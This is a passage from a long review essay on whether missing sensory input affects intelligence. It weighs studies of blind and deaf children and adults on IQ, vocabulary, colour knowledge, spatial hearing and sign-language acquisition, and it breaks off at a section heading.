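Cassar, Tambelli and colleagues (2022), in *A Haptic Nonverbal Cognitive Test for Children and Adolescents With Visual Impairment*, gave 22 tactile matrix puzzles to 25 people aged 10 to 16 who were blind or had severe low vision, and to 25 sighted people of the same ages. The sighted group scored significantly higher on the puzzles, but the groups did not differ significantly on the verbal comprehension and working memory parts of the WISC-IV.

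This is the clearest evidence against the view that blindness does not affect fluid intelligence, because matrix puzzles are the standard measure of it. Cassar and colleagues found a high correlation between scores on their tactile version and on the usual printed matrices, but they could check this only in the sighted group. Sighted people may picture the shapes they feel and then solve the puzzle much as they would on paper. Because people who have never seen must solve it some other way, the correlation is not evidence that the test measures the same ability in both groups.

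Scores on touch tests depend heavily on how well a person explores things by hand. In an experiment that Warren describes, blind adolescents judged whether an edge was curved or straight more accurately than blindfolded sighted ones did. The blind participants more often laid four fingers along the edge at once, and sighted participants improved when the experimenter told them to do the same. In another experiment, Berla and Butterfield gave young braille readers three training sessions in noticing the distinctive parts of a raised outline, such as "parts that stick out". Afterwards, 84 per cent of the trained children did better at finding a matching shape. Three sessions are unlikely to have changed the children's intelligence, so a low score on a touch test can come from poor technique.

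Experience with pictures may also affect scores, since a person born blind may never have needed to learn how a drawing represents anything. Heller and Brackett, in *Superior haptic perceptual selectivity in late-blind and very-low-vision subjects*, used a raised version of a test in which a person looks for a simple shape hidden in a complicated one. People born blind were as accurate as blindfolded sighted people, and faster. The most accurate were people who had lost their sight later or still had a little, and who therefore had both practice using touch and some knowledge of pictures.

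The ITVIC results from Gabrialavi's Lithuanian sample support the same conclusion. Scores on the shape analogies grouped with scores on recognising a shape by touch, while scores on the verbal analogies grouped with scores on the memory tasks. If both kinds of analogy mainly measured reasoning, their scores should have grouped together. However, the sample was small, and the test's developers had found a separate reasoning factor among Dutch children.

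Children with higher verbal IQs did better on every touch task, so reasoning still affects scores on these tests. *Results of the Intelligence Test for Visually Impaired Children (ITVIC)* (1991) reports that the relations between the subtests, and how well the subtests predict other outcomes, differ between children with and without usable vision. A touch score may therefore not mean the same thing for all blind children, let alone for blind and sighted children.

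### Why the studies disagree

Cassar and colleagues' finding of no significant difference doesn't contradict the verbal deficit of 10 IQ points found in Austria, because their study could easily have missed a deficit of that size. A study with 25 people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 12 points, and a study with 15 in each group has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 16 points. The equal scores on word clues and analogies likewise rule out only a large weakness in verbal reasoning.

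The samples also differ in how blind the participants were. Rindermann and colleagues counted children as blind if their visual acuity was below one twentieth of normal, which allows for some useful sight, and a quarter of their blind and visually impaired children had lost vision after birth. Of the 42 blind children in Lithuania, 29 had some usable vision. The participants born blind in the study by Heled and colleagues could not see light, and those tested by Arcos and colleagues saw little or no light. These two small studies of adults therefore included the people who had received the least visual data, and neither found a clear deficit in reasoning or vocabulary.

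However, these adults were not typical. Arcos and colleagues recruited their blind participants at national conventions of blind people, and these participants had an average of 16 years of education. Comparing them with sighted people who had equally long educations controls for schooling, but it can hide an effect of blindness. If blindness makes it harder to get through university, blind graduates will tend to be cleverer than sighted graduates. The two groups could then score equally even if blindness had lowered the average score of blind people as a whole. This selection effect cannot explain why the blind adults did so much better on letters than on other sounds, but it weakens any claim that blind people's reasoning is normal.

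The studies also differ in whether they included people with additional disabilities. Most excluded people with neurological or multiple disabilities, but Gabrialavi tested most of the blind pupils in a country and gives additional learning disabilities as one reason their scores varied so much. Her average of 95.8 may therefore underestimate the verbal intelligence of children whose only disability is blindness. Strict exclusion may instead make averages too high, because if lack of sight itself delays some children's development, researchers may exclude those children.

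Schooling may matter as much as any of this. Rindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the special schools, with specialist staff and teaching designed for blind pupils, may have been better than the ordinary schools attended by the sighted children in their study. This could have raised the blind children's scores. In Lithuania, however, blind children who boarded during the week had lower verbal scores than those who lived at home. Boarding may not be the cause, since families decide where a child lives for many reasons, but the difference shows that a sample from one kind of school may misrepresent blind children in general.

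### Fluid intelligence and the amount of data lost

The evidence shows that reasoning does not require sight. Adults who have never seen light can infer the meaning of unknown words and draw conclusions from spoken premises about as well as blindfolded sighted adults. But the evidence is not enough to show that blindness has no effect on average fluid intelligence. Rączy and Korczyk support their statement that blind people score similarly to sighted people by citing work by Vander Kolk from 1982, which they also list as evidence about the Wechsler verbal scale. The usual summary that blind people are just as intelligent therefore rests partly on tests that hardly measure fluid intelligence. In the only matrix comparison here, the sighted group did better, and nobody yet knows how much of that gap comes from reasoning and how much from touch.

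Even so, the deficits are hard to reconcile with the quantity claim. The largest clear deficit is 10 to 12 points on verbal comprehension, and a child who scores that far below the population average still outscores more than a fifth of the population. Estimates of how much of a child's sensory data blindness removes range from about a third to more than 99 per cent, and no formula converts that loss into IQ points, so the size of the deficit cannot settle the question alone. But if the claim were true, blind people should score lower on every kind of test, and they do better on one of the main components of the Wechsler scales. A simpler explanation for the weakness in verbal knowledge is that sight supplies some of the facts needed to answer the questions.

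Comparing people with more sight to people with less is a stronger test. In South Africa and Austria, visually impaired children scored about as low as blind children on verbal comprehension. In Gabrialavi's study, partially sighted children had a slightly lower verbal IQ than blind children, and Smits and Mommers found the same ranking in the Netherlands in 1976. Among the blind children in Lithuania, visual acuity did not predict verbal IQ, and the best predictor was whether they boarded.

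Years of past sight made little difference either. In the South African and Austrian study, children who lost vision after birth had slightly lower verbal scores than those visually impaired from birth. In the study by Heled and colleagues, people who had seen for about 20 years before going blind did not differ significantly from people born blind on either reasoning test, but they had worse working memory.

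These comparisons have weaknesses. Losing one's sight is disruptive and may set back a child's schooling, and in Lithuania the parents of partially sighted children were less likely to have a university degree than the parents of blind children. It is also unknown how much visual data people with low vision receive. But if the total amount of visual data mattered greatly, people who had received years of it should have clearly outscored people who had received none, and on the verbal and memory tests they did not.

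## What people born blind know, and what develops late or stays weak

Children born blind usually start talking later than sighted children, but as adults they know a good deal about colour, light and the appearance of things they have never touched. Their lasting weaknesses are narrower and mostly spatial.

### First words

*The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, by Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, is the largest study of blind toddlers' vocabulary. It compared 40 children born blind with norms from 6,574 sighted children. The blind children were between 7 and 57 months old, saw no more than faint light and had no other diagnosis. Their parents ticked the words their child said on a standard checklist of up to 680 words. The researchers then worked out the age at which an average sighted child says that many words. A blind 30-month-old who says 300 words, as many as an average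 sighted 25-month-old, counts as 5 months behind.

The blind children, whose average age was 24 months, were on average 7.2 months behind the average sighted child. They ranged from 11 months ahead to 44.5 months behind, and about a fifth were ahead.

Campbell and colleagues found that the gap widened by about two weeks with every month of age, or nearly six months a year. Part of this widening may come from the method. A child's delay cannot exceed their age, so older children can show larger delays. The checklist is also meant for children up to 30 months, so a four-year-old who says nearly all its words may look delayed because the list is too short.

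Blind adults do as well as sighted adults on many language tasks, which suggests that most blind children eventually catch up, though nobody has established when. The verbal deficits of 10 to 12 IQ points among blind pupils in South Africa and Austria suggest that some are still behind at school age. Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, write that blind children learn language "largely without issue", which fairly describes the eventual outcome for most of them but not their first few years.

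The delay fits the quantity claim better than the adult test scores do, at least on some estimates of how much sensory data sight supplies. If sight provides a third to a half of a child's sensory data, a blind two-year-old has received as much as a sighted child of 12 to 16 months. This is close to the vocabulary age of 17 months that Campbell and colleagues found. If sight provides 99 per cent, the blind two-year-old has received only as much as a sighted baby gets in its first week, long before babies start to talk.

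Blindness also makes it harder to learn words from parents, who tend to name what a child is looking at, reaching for or pointing to. Parents can't use a blind child's gaze in this way, and blind infants start reaching towards things that make a noise only at about 8 to 12 months. They are also slower to develop joint attention, in which the child and an adult attend to the same thing and know it. So a blind child may hear as many words as a sighted child, but less often when it is clear what they refer to. This explanation concerns the timing of a few thousand useful moments and has little to do with the total amount of sensory data.

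That can't be the whole explanation, though. If blind children struggled mainly to match words to visible things, their first words should differ greatly from those of sighted children. Campbell and colleagues paired each blind child who had begun to talk with a sighted child who said the same number of words, and found no significant difference in the kinds of words they used. Both groups mostly said short, concrete nouns, most of which sighted adults associate with vision.

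The difference appeared only when the researchers separated visual words for things that other senses can also perceive, such as "table", from words for things perceived almost entirely by sight, such as "light". Blind children were less likely to say words like "light". *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) reports a similar pattern in blind and deaf toddlers. Before the age of two, they said some words for things they could not perceive, but fewer than words for things they could.

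Grammar develops about half a year late as well. *The Interdependence of Vocabulary & Morphosyntax Development in Blind and Sighted Children* reports that blind children's grammar is level with that of sighted children who have the same vocabulary. Blindness therefore seems to delay the start of language without changing the order in which its parts develop.

### What a blind child means by "see"

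A child could say "look" and "red" without understanding them. The philosopher John Locke thought that blind people could use colour words only in this way. A blind man might learn to say that marigolds are yellow, but he could easily suppose that "yellow" named their texture.

The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman tested this idea in *Language and Experience* (1985), partly by studying a blind girl called Kelli. Kim, Elli and Bedny summarise the results in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019). Young blind children understood that a person can look without seeing, as when someone searches a shelf and misses the book. At four, Kelli knew that physical objects have colours but ideas don't, and that only the eyes can perceive colour. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

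Adults born blind know that a stare is long and intense while a peek is brief, and that a flash is bright while a glow is dim. They judge orange to be close to red and far from blue. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from early life even share the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

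*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Knowing that a ripe tomato is red is of little use to someone who finds one by touch and smell.

### Working out what an animal looks like

Kim and colleagues tested whether blind people learn what things look like by remembering what sighted people say about them. They used animals, many of which few blind people have ever touched. They gave 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals, in braille or print, and asked them to sort the cards by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

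If blind people learn from descriptions, they should agree with sighted people most about the features that are easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues measured ease of description with an index that is higher when sighted people use fewer words and agree on which words to use. The table compares this index with the correlation between the blind and sighted groups' sortings.

| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
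|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The result was the reverse of the prediction. Sighted people described colours briefly and consistently, yet colour was what blind people knew least about.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. This works well for shape but badly for colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

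The mistakes support this explanation. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. Over half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, while most sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

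Colours might also be easy to describe but rarely mentioned. Kim and colleagues considered this and knew of no evidence for it. In a published reply, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) analysed large collections of text and argued that sighted people's language is little help in learning animals' typical colours. People have no reason to tell each other that a crow is black. If that is right, the low agreement on colour shows only that blind people hear few useful descriptions, not that they neglect them. The mistakes about hippos and sharks are better evidence that blind people rely on inference, because nobody describes a hippo as furry.

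Individual blind people also share less of this knowledge with sighted people than the group correlations suggest. When participants ranked animals by size, the two groups' average rankings were nearly identical, but an individual blind person agreed with the sighted ranking about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for a sighted person. Blind participants knew that elephants are bigger than cows, but did not consistently know that bears are. Animals may be an especially hard case. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a preregistered study from 2025, found that blind and sighted people shared much of their knowledge of objects and animals, but differed most over animals.

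### Causes and purposes

Blind people understand the reasons for objects' colours better than they know the colours themselves. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted adults about the colours of natural and manufactured things. Blind participants were less likely to know the usual colour of a particular thing, such as a banana. But they agreed with sighted participants about how likely two things of the same kind are to have the same colour. For example, two stop signs probably match because drivers have to recognise them, whereas two cars may well differ. The two groups also made similar judgments about invented objects, whose colours they could not have memorised.

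Hauptman, Keil and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning more directly in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025). They asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. The 60 objects formed pairs of similar shape, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. In each pair, bright colours help the first object do its job but not the second.

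Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to the fairy tales and the sweets, by about the same margin. Each blind participant's answers correlated with those of a separate sighted group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for sighted participants. The two groups' explanations differed. A sighted participant said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

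Hauptman and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the blind participants use a causal theory, reasoning from what the maker wanted to what the object looks like. The blind participants' answers had a correlation of 0.82 with a third group's ratings of how much colour helps each object's purpose. But the correlation was just as high for the sighted participants (0.84), who could have remembered what the objects look like, so it cannot show how either group reached its answers.

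The researchers also asked the questions of a version of the language model GPT-4 trained only on text. Its answers had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of individual participants in both groups. Text evidently contains much of this information, and a learner might extract it from which words occur together, without any theory of what makers want. Hauptman and colleagues doubt that people learn this way, because people read far less text than GPT-4 was trained on and remember less of it. Their doubt is plausible, and the judgments about invented objects support it, but the experiment with colourful objects doesn't settle whether they are right.

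Either way, language and inference replace a large amount of missing visual data. Blind people receive only a few words about stop signs, even if, as a defender of the sensory-data argument could say, they are borrowing data from the people who saw the signs first. If those words can teach them much of what sighted people learn from years of looking, a learner must get less from a byte of sight than from a byte of language.

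### Judging space by sound

Some abilities suffer when visual data is missing, and neither language nor inference makes up for it. The clearest example is auditory spatial bisection, in which a person hears three sounds, one after another, from different places and says whether the second was closer in space to the first or the third.

Vercillo, Burr and Gori (2016), in *Early visual deprivation severely compromises the auditory sense of space*, used a row of 23 loudspeakers to test eight children born blind, who were about 11 years old on average, and blindfolded sighted children of similar ages. In one task, the children heard three sounds. The first and third came from the far left and far right, and the researchers varied the position of the second. They measured how far from the midpoint the second sound had to be for a child to tell which side it was on about 84 per cent of the time.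 Sighted children needed 4.9 degrees and blind children 17 degrees.

The blind children could hear well and follow instructions. When the three sounds came from one loudspeaker and the children judged whether the second was closer *in time* to the first or the third, the two groups were about equally precise.

The difference was smaller on a simpler spatial task, in which children heard two sounds and said which was further to the right (18 degrees for blind children and 12 for sighted ones). Monica Gori and colleagues had earlier found that adults born blind were normal at this simpler task but severely impaired at bisection. Vercillo and colleagues infer that the simpler ability recovers with age, although they did not follow the same children as they grew up.

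Their explanation is that vision calibrates hearing. A sighted child constantly hears sounds and sees where they come from, and so learns how differences in the sound reaching each ear correspond to positions in the room. A blind child can compare a sound with the position of their own head, which is enough to tell left from right. Bisection requires judging the distances between sounds in the room, which apparently a child can't learn to do well enough from touch and movement.

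Blindness impairs only some kinds of spatial hearing. Vercillo and colleagues cite several studies in which blind adults located single sounds at least as accurately as sighted people. *Peripersonal space representation develops independently from visual experience* concludes, partly from tests of ten adults born blind, that the way people represent the space immediately around their bodies develops independently of sight.

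### Judging shape by touch

Results for touch are more mixed. In *The role of visual experience in haptic spatial perception* (2025), Coelho, Aguilar Ramirez and colleagues had participants feel a model made of two LEGO pieces for eight seconds with one hand. The experimenter then took the model apart and dropped the pieces into a bowl with ten others, and the participant had to find them by touch. The seven people blind from birth averaged 5.5 errors, compared with 2.5 for the nine who had lost their sight between the ages of 17 and 46 and 2.0 for the 52 blindfolded sighted people. The groups took about the same amount of time.

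Early sight seems to have given the late-blind group a lasting advantage. People blind from birth should have done best if practice with touch were all that mattered, but they did not. In the reasoning tests by Heled and colleagues, by contrast, about 20 years of sight made no clear difference.

The LEGO result is not strong evidence on its own. Coelho and colleagues call the comparison of early and late blindness exploratory, and with seven people in a group, one or two clumsy participants can shift the average. Most of the late-blind participants could also still see lights and shadows. Errors correlated at 0.91 with the share of life a person had spent blind, but much of this may just reflect the difference between the groups, since that share is 100 per cent for everyone born blind. Other studies have found that blind people recognise shapes by touch as well as sighted people, or better.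 The bisection result is more convincing because the effect is much larger and appears in both children and adults.

These spatial deficits are evidence that some abilities need a particular kind of sensory data. The same blind children had normal timing, so the deficits do little to support the claim that intelligence depends on how much sensory data a person receives.

### Developmental setback and autism

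Some children born blind develop fairly normally for a year or more, then stall or lose skills, often including speech and interest in other people. Clinicians call this developmental setback. They also diagnose autism more often in children born blind than in sighted children. Most studies of blind people's abilities exclude many of these children.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is the lack of vision itself. Sighted infants learn about other people largely by following their gaze and watching their faces, which blind infants can't do. The other explanation is that many causes of blindness also affect the brain. Campbell and colleagues note that blindness from birth is often part of a syndrome with wide-ranging symptoms.

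Campbell and colleagues compared the vocabulary of children whose blindness comes from the eye alone with that of children whose condition involves the brain or the optic nerve. This comparison could help separate the effect of missing vision from that of a shared cause. The 18 children with a problem in the eye were 3.9 months behind on average, and the 13 with optic nerve hypoplasia (an underdeveloped optic nerve) or another central condition were 12.1 months behind, which supports the shared-cause explanation. But children with no light perception were 12.4 months behind and those with a little were 5.1 months behind, as you would expect if missing vision were the cause. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with so few children, the study could easily have missed a real effect of either kind.

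Autism is hard to diagnose in blind children because clinicians look for it partly in a child's eye contact, pointing and joint attention. A blind child cannot make eye contact, and Campbell and colleagues cite evidence that blind children point less and develop joint attention late. Clinicians may therefore mistake the direct effects of blindness for autism in some blind children, and miss autism in others by attributing its signs to blindness.

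If missing vision does cause developmental setback in some children, sight matters more to early mental development than the scores of blind graduates suggest. Even then, the setback would probably come from losing contact with other people. If so, children whose families find other ways to hold their attention should be at less risk, although they receive no more visual data.

### What the visual cortex does instead

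The visual cortex, in the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, is still active in people born blind. Vercillo and colleagues describe how, when sight is lost early in life, when the cortex is most adaptable, connections from the other senses take over much of this area.

The area also takes on more abstract tasks. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reviews evidence that it responds to language and to cognitive control, the ability to direct attention and actions. Brain scans have also shown it responding to arithmetic. *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex of the blind*, a study of 17 people, nearly all blind from birth or early childhood, reports that groups of neurons there fire in time with the rhythm of speech.

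Other parts of the brain's organisation seem not to need sight. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared 21 adults born blind with 22 sighted adults and found that the brain becomes specialised for 'visual' concepts even in people who have never seen. One would expect this if the brain starts with some of its organisation built in, or if language can shape it as well as sight can.

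A blind person's brain may therefore devote more of its cortex to each sentence it hears than a sighted person's does. So a normal verbal score in a blind adult does not show how well a brain would do if it lost its visual data and could not reuse the visual cortex. A defender of the sensory-data argument could say that blind people make up for less data with more processing, but this would concede that the amount of data does not by itself determine a person's intelligence.

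It is also uncertain how much the extra cortex helps. Blind people may understand very complicated sentences better than sighted people, and *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* gives two possible reasons. The visual cortex may supply additional processing power, or blind people may have had more practice at getting the meaning from the words alone, because they cannot see what the speaker is talking about.

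## Deaf people and the effect of missing early language

All deaf children miss sound, but only some also miss early language. A deaf child of signing parents receives a full language by sight from birth. If the parents don't sign and hearing aids don't make speech clear, the child may receive very little language for years. Comparing deaf children with hearing children therefore mixes the effects of missing sound and missing language. Comparing deaf children who had sign language from birth with those who did not comes closer to isolating the effect of missing language.

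Most deaf children are at risk of both losses. Over 90 per cent have hearing parents who don't sign, according to *Deaf children's non-verbal working memory is impacted by their language experience* (Marshall, Jones and colleagues, 2015). Some of these parents learn to sign, but beginners can't offer as much language as fluent signers. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve electrically, don't provide the quality of speech that hearing children get. Humphries, Kushalnagar and colleagues warn that deaf children who receive no sign language early on may never become fluent in any language, a risk researchers call language deprivation.

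### Fifty years of IQ tests

The first psychologists to test deaf children used verbal questions, and the low scores made the children look intellectually disabled. According to Vernon (1968), in *Fifty years of Research on the Intelligence of Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Children*, Pintner and Patterson obtained such scores in 1915, concluded that the scores reflected a lack of language, and devised a test without words. Deaf children did better on it but still scored below hearing children. In 1921, Reamer gave six non-language tests to 2,500 deaf children and found them about two years behind. In 1928, Drever and Collins gave practical puzzles to 200 deaf and 200 hearing children and were the first to report that the two groups scored about equally.

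Vernon then lists 37 studies from 1930 to 1967. Their averages range from 69 to over 116, but he concludes that deaf children without other disabilities do about as well as hearing children on performance tests, which involve pictures, puzzles and blocks. He gives more weight to examiners with experience of deaf children, who found smaller gaps between the two groups. That is sensible, because children will score low if the examiner can't explain the task. But nearly all the samples came from schools for deaf children, so they left out children the schools had rejected as too slow to teach.

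Vernon's own studies show how much the cause of deafness matters.

| Cause of deafness | Children | Mean performance IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 66 | 114 |
| Meningitis | 92 | 96 |
| Rubella during the mother's pregnancy | 98 | 95 |
| Rhesus incompatibility between mother and child | 39 | 94 |
| Premature birth | 115 | 89 |

The 410 children together average 96.5, which looks like a small effect of deafness, but the highest and lowest groups are 25 points apart even though all the children were deaf. Vernon's explanation is that premature birth and these illnesses can damage the brain as well as the ears.

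### Equal on puzzles, lower on words

In *Deafness, Deprivation, and IQ*, the psychologist Jeffery Braden (1994) combined a much larger set of results, 324 samples from 193 studies, and found that deaf people had an average IQ of 97.1. They averaged 100.0 on performance tests and 85.5 on verbal tests, though only 32 samples had taken the latter. On nonverbal tests that don't involve handling objects, such as matrix puzzles, they averaged 94.6 across 77 studies.

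These averages fit Gwern's distinction between language and fluid intelligence better than Patel's claim of the "same general intelligence". Gwern's version also needs a qualification, because deaf people scored about 5 points below the norm on matrix puzzles, which measure fluid intelligence more directly than block patterns do.

One explanation for the shortfall is that talking to oneself helps with matrices. Another is that deaf children answer them impulsively. A misplaced block makes the pattern look wrong, so a child can correct it, but a matrix puzzle gives no such feedback. In a small experiment with 21 deaf and 21 hearing children, Braden and his co-workers found that the two groups scored similarly on the Wechsler performance tasks, but the deaf children did worse on a test that required little handling and finished it sooner. If haste was the cause, the matrix scores underestimate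 how well deaf children can reason.

In a 1992 review, Braden found that deaf people's measured IQ also varied substantially with how the test was administered. When Sullivan tested the same deaf children several times, they scored higher on performance tasks if the examiner gave instructions in both speech and signs than if the examiner used only speech or only gestures.

Newer results are also mixed. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* describes a recent systematic review that concluded deaf children may score lower on several kinds of IQ test, although some of the reviewed studies found no difference. In *Implicit learning of non-verbal regularities by deaf children with cochlear implants*, all the children scored in the normal range on matrix puzzles, but the deaf children scored significantly lower than the hearing children.

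The verbal average of 85.5 is hard to interpret because most examiners asked the questions in a spoken or written language that the children had never properly heard. In 1984, Miller put the Wechsler verbal questions into signs, and deaf children averaged 96.4. This suggests that much of the usual deficit comes from the language of the test. But Miller repeated questions that children failed up to three times, each time in a form closer to American Sign Language, and the hearing children whose scores set the norms did not get this help.

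Children with more severe hearing loss also tend to have lower verbal IQ scores, but their nonverbal scores hardly differ. Braden reports an average correlation between severity and verbal IQ of −0.49, from four studies, and between severity and nonverbal IQ of 0.05, from twelve.

### Braden's argument about environment

Braden used these results to argue that environment has little effect on nonverbal intelligence. Deafness drastically changes a child's environment: parents and child struggle to communicate, other children leave the deaf child out, and the child misses ordinary conversation. Yet there is no reason to think that children who lose their hearing through illness inherited less intelligence than others. Braden reasoned that if environment mattered greatly to nonverbal intelligence, deaf children should score low on nonverbal tests. They score close to the norm, so he attributed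 most of the variation in nonverbal intelligence to genes. Vernon had reasoned similarly in 1968, suggesting that neither language nor what he called cultural deprivation influenced intelligence as much as people assumed.

The argument works better against particular environmental explanations, such as the idea that children need a lot of spoken conversation to become good at block puzzles, than against environment in general. A deaf child still sees, handles toys, and in most of these studies goes to school. If schooling raises nonverbal scores, comparing deaf and hearing pupils won't show it, because both groups go to school.

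A normal average can also hide effects that cancel each other out. In *The Study of Deaf People's Intelligence*, Braden lists high rates of physical trauma among the conditions that come with deafness. Trauma should lower scores, while practice with visual and manual tasks might raise them. He acknowledges in *Deafness as a Natural Experiment* that deaf children of hearing parents lose more than language, which makes it hard to tell which effects combine to produce a score near 100.

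As further evidence for a genetic explanation, Braden cites a 1992 study by Paquin, in which the nonverbal IQs of deaf parents and their deaf children correlated at close to 0.5, as simple genetic models predict. But these parents also raised their children, so the correlation could partly reflect what the children learned from them.

### Deaf children of deaf parents

Deaf children of deaf parents often score higher on nonverbal tests than other deaf children, and sometimes higher than hearing children. In Braden's collection, deaf children of deaf parents averaged 108.0, those with hearing parents and a deaf brother or sister averaged 103.6, and other deaf children of hearing parents averaged 99.2.

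Early language could be only part of the explanation. Deaf parents usually sign to their children from birth, and a deaf sibling gives a child someone to sign with and gives hearing parents more reason to learn. But hearing children also have language from birth, so early language doesn't explain why deaf children of deaf parents would do 8 points better than they do.

Differences in the cause of deafness could explain part of the gap. Children with deaf parents or siblings are usually deaf for genetic reasons, so fewer of them have had an illness that might also harm the brain. *Identifying Developmental Language Disorder in Deaf Children with Cochlear Implants* notes that low nonverbal IQ is more common among deaf children than hearing ones, especially among deaf children with hearing parents and non-hereditary deafness. In Braden's collection, deaf people with additional disabilities averaged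 89.8, compared with 102.2 for those without. But when Kusché and colleagues matched genetically deaf children with other deaf children on additional disabilities, hearing loss and social status in 1983, the genetically deaf children still scored higher.

Paquin found that the deaf parents had above-average nonverbal IQs. Deaf people who marry each other and have children may be unusually able, and their children may inherit some of that ability. This can't explain the higher scores of deaf siblings with hearing parents, because those parents didn't choose each other for genes they didn't know they carried. Conrad and Weiskrantz suspected that researchers had recruited unrepresentative families, though Braden thought his data ruled this out.

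The advantage of deaf children of deaf parents over hearing children may also depend on the test. Braden found in 1987 that these deaf children moved their hands faster than hearing children, and performance tests often reward speed. On the untimed Raven matrices in the same study, they averaged 47.2 correct answers, slightly more than deaf children of hearing parents (45.7) but fewer than hearing children (50.3).

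### Working memory in children who sign

Marshall and colleagues tried to separate the effects of sound and language by testing working memory in 55 British children aged 6 to 11. Eight were deaf and had learned British Sign Language from deaf parents since birth. Another 19 deaf children had started to sign later, at an average age of nearly three, though one started at seven months and one at nine years. The remaining 28 could hear. All the deaf children had been born deaf, and none had known learning difficulties. Both deaf groups should do badly if missing sound harms working memory, but only the later signers should do badly if the harm comes from missing early language.

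The researchers used two tasks that required no words. In one, the examiner tapped a sequence of blocks and the child repeated it, forwards or backwards. In the other, the child saw several sets of three shapes, picked the odd one out in each, and then pointed to where the odd ones had been. The second task is harder because the child must compare shapes while remembering positions.

The table gives the average scores. The matrix reasoning scores are converted here to the IQ scale, and the other scores are adjusted for age and matrix reasoning.

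| Measure | Signed from birth | Signed later | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks forwards | 7.0 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Blocks backwards | 5.8 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Odd one out | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.1 |
| Vocabulary | 76 | 60 | 92 |
| Matrix reasoning | 118 | 97 | 109 |

The later signers did significantly worse than the hearing children on the blocks backwards and odd-one-out tasks. Marshall and colleagues write in their abstract that the later signers also did worse than the children who had signed from birth, but this difference was not significant after the adjustments. In the odd-one-out task, the children who had signed from birth scored about midway between the other two groups. There were only eight children in this group, so the study can't rule out that missing sound also has an effect.

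The adjustment for matrix reasoning may also hide an effect. The later signers scored 21 points lower on matrices than the children who signed from birth. If early language helps children learn to reason, adjusting for reasoning removes some of the effect the researchers were looking for. If the gap instead comes from family background or the cause of deafness, the adjustment is appropriate. The study does not show which explanation is right, and a gap that large between such small groups is probably partly due to chance.

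Vocabulary strongly predicted scores on the odd-one-out task, even among children of the same age and matrix score. Age and matrix scores explained 23 per cent of the variation in scores. Adding two language measures raised this to 47 per cent, though only one of them, vocabulary, made a clear contribution. This correlation could arise because language supports memory or because children with good memories learn more words.

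Earlier experiments suggest that sound itself is probably not essential for remembering sequences. Deaf signers recall about five signed digits in order, while hearing people recall about seven spoken ones. But Marshall and colleagues cite work by Bavelier and others showing that hearing people who sign also remember fewer items in sign than in speech. These people had heard sound all their lives, so the difference probably arises because speech suits the task better. Deaf signers also remember longer sequences of tapped blocks than hearing people who don't sign, and one study found that hearing children improved on nonverbal memory tasks after a year of learning to sign.

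### People who invented their own gestures

All the children in the British study had been exposed to a sign language by the age of nine. Some deaf people in Nicaragua reached adulthood without learning any established language. They communicated with their hearing families through gestures they had invented, which linguists call homesign.

Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied adult homesigners in Nicaragua who had jobs, used money and lived among people who counted. The researchers showed them a set of objects and asked them to produce a set of the same size. They could do this with up to three objects. With larger sets they came close but often got the number wrong, and they held up the wrong number of fingers when describing such sets. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school could match the larger sets, so a lack of schooling was not the reason.

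These adults could see every object in front of them and had spent decades seeing and handling things in quantity, but that experience didn't teach them to tell exactly seven from exactly eight. LeCun's view that people get most of their knowledge from observing and interacting with the world fits the rest of their lives well enough. They may have lacked something quite specific, a list of number words, which people have to learn from others. A person without one can be intelligent in other ways. The study included only a handful of people and did not measure their general intelligence.

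Other deaf Nicaraguans created a language together, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. When new schools brought deaf children into contact from the late 1970s, the children combined their gestures into a shared system. Younger pupils who joined later made it richer, so people who entered in the schools' early years learned a simpler language than those who came after them.

Pyers and Senghas (2009) used this difference to test whether language helps people reason about beliefs. In a typical story, one person puts a toy away, another secretly moves it, and the participant has to predict where the first person will look. To answer correctly, the participant has to understand that people act on their beliefs, even false ones. Hearing children usually manage this well before they finish primary school.

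The researchers used a picture version of the task that needed little language. Older signers from the first group of pupils did worse than younger signers from the next group, although the older signers had more years of experience with other people. About two years later, the older signers used more signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and they did better on the task.

These results count against the claim that intelligence depends on the quantity of sensory data, because the people who had taken in more visual data did worse. The samples were again small, and the groups differed in more than their language, including how much contact they had with other signers. The improvement does show that adults can still acquire this ability after early deprivation has delayed it.

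### Learning a first language late

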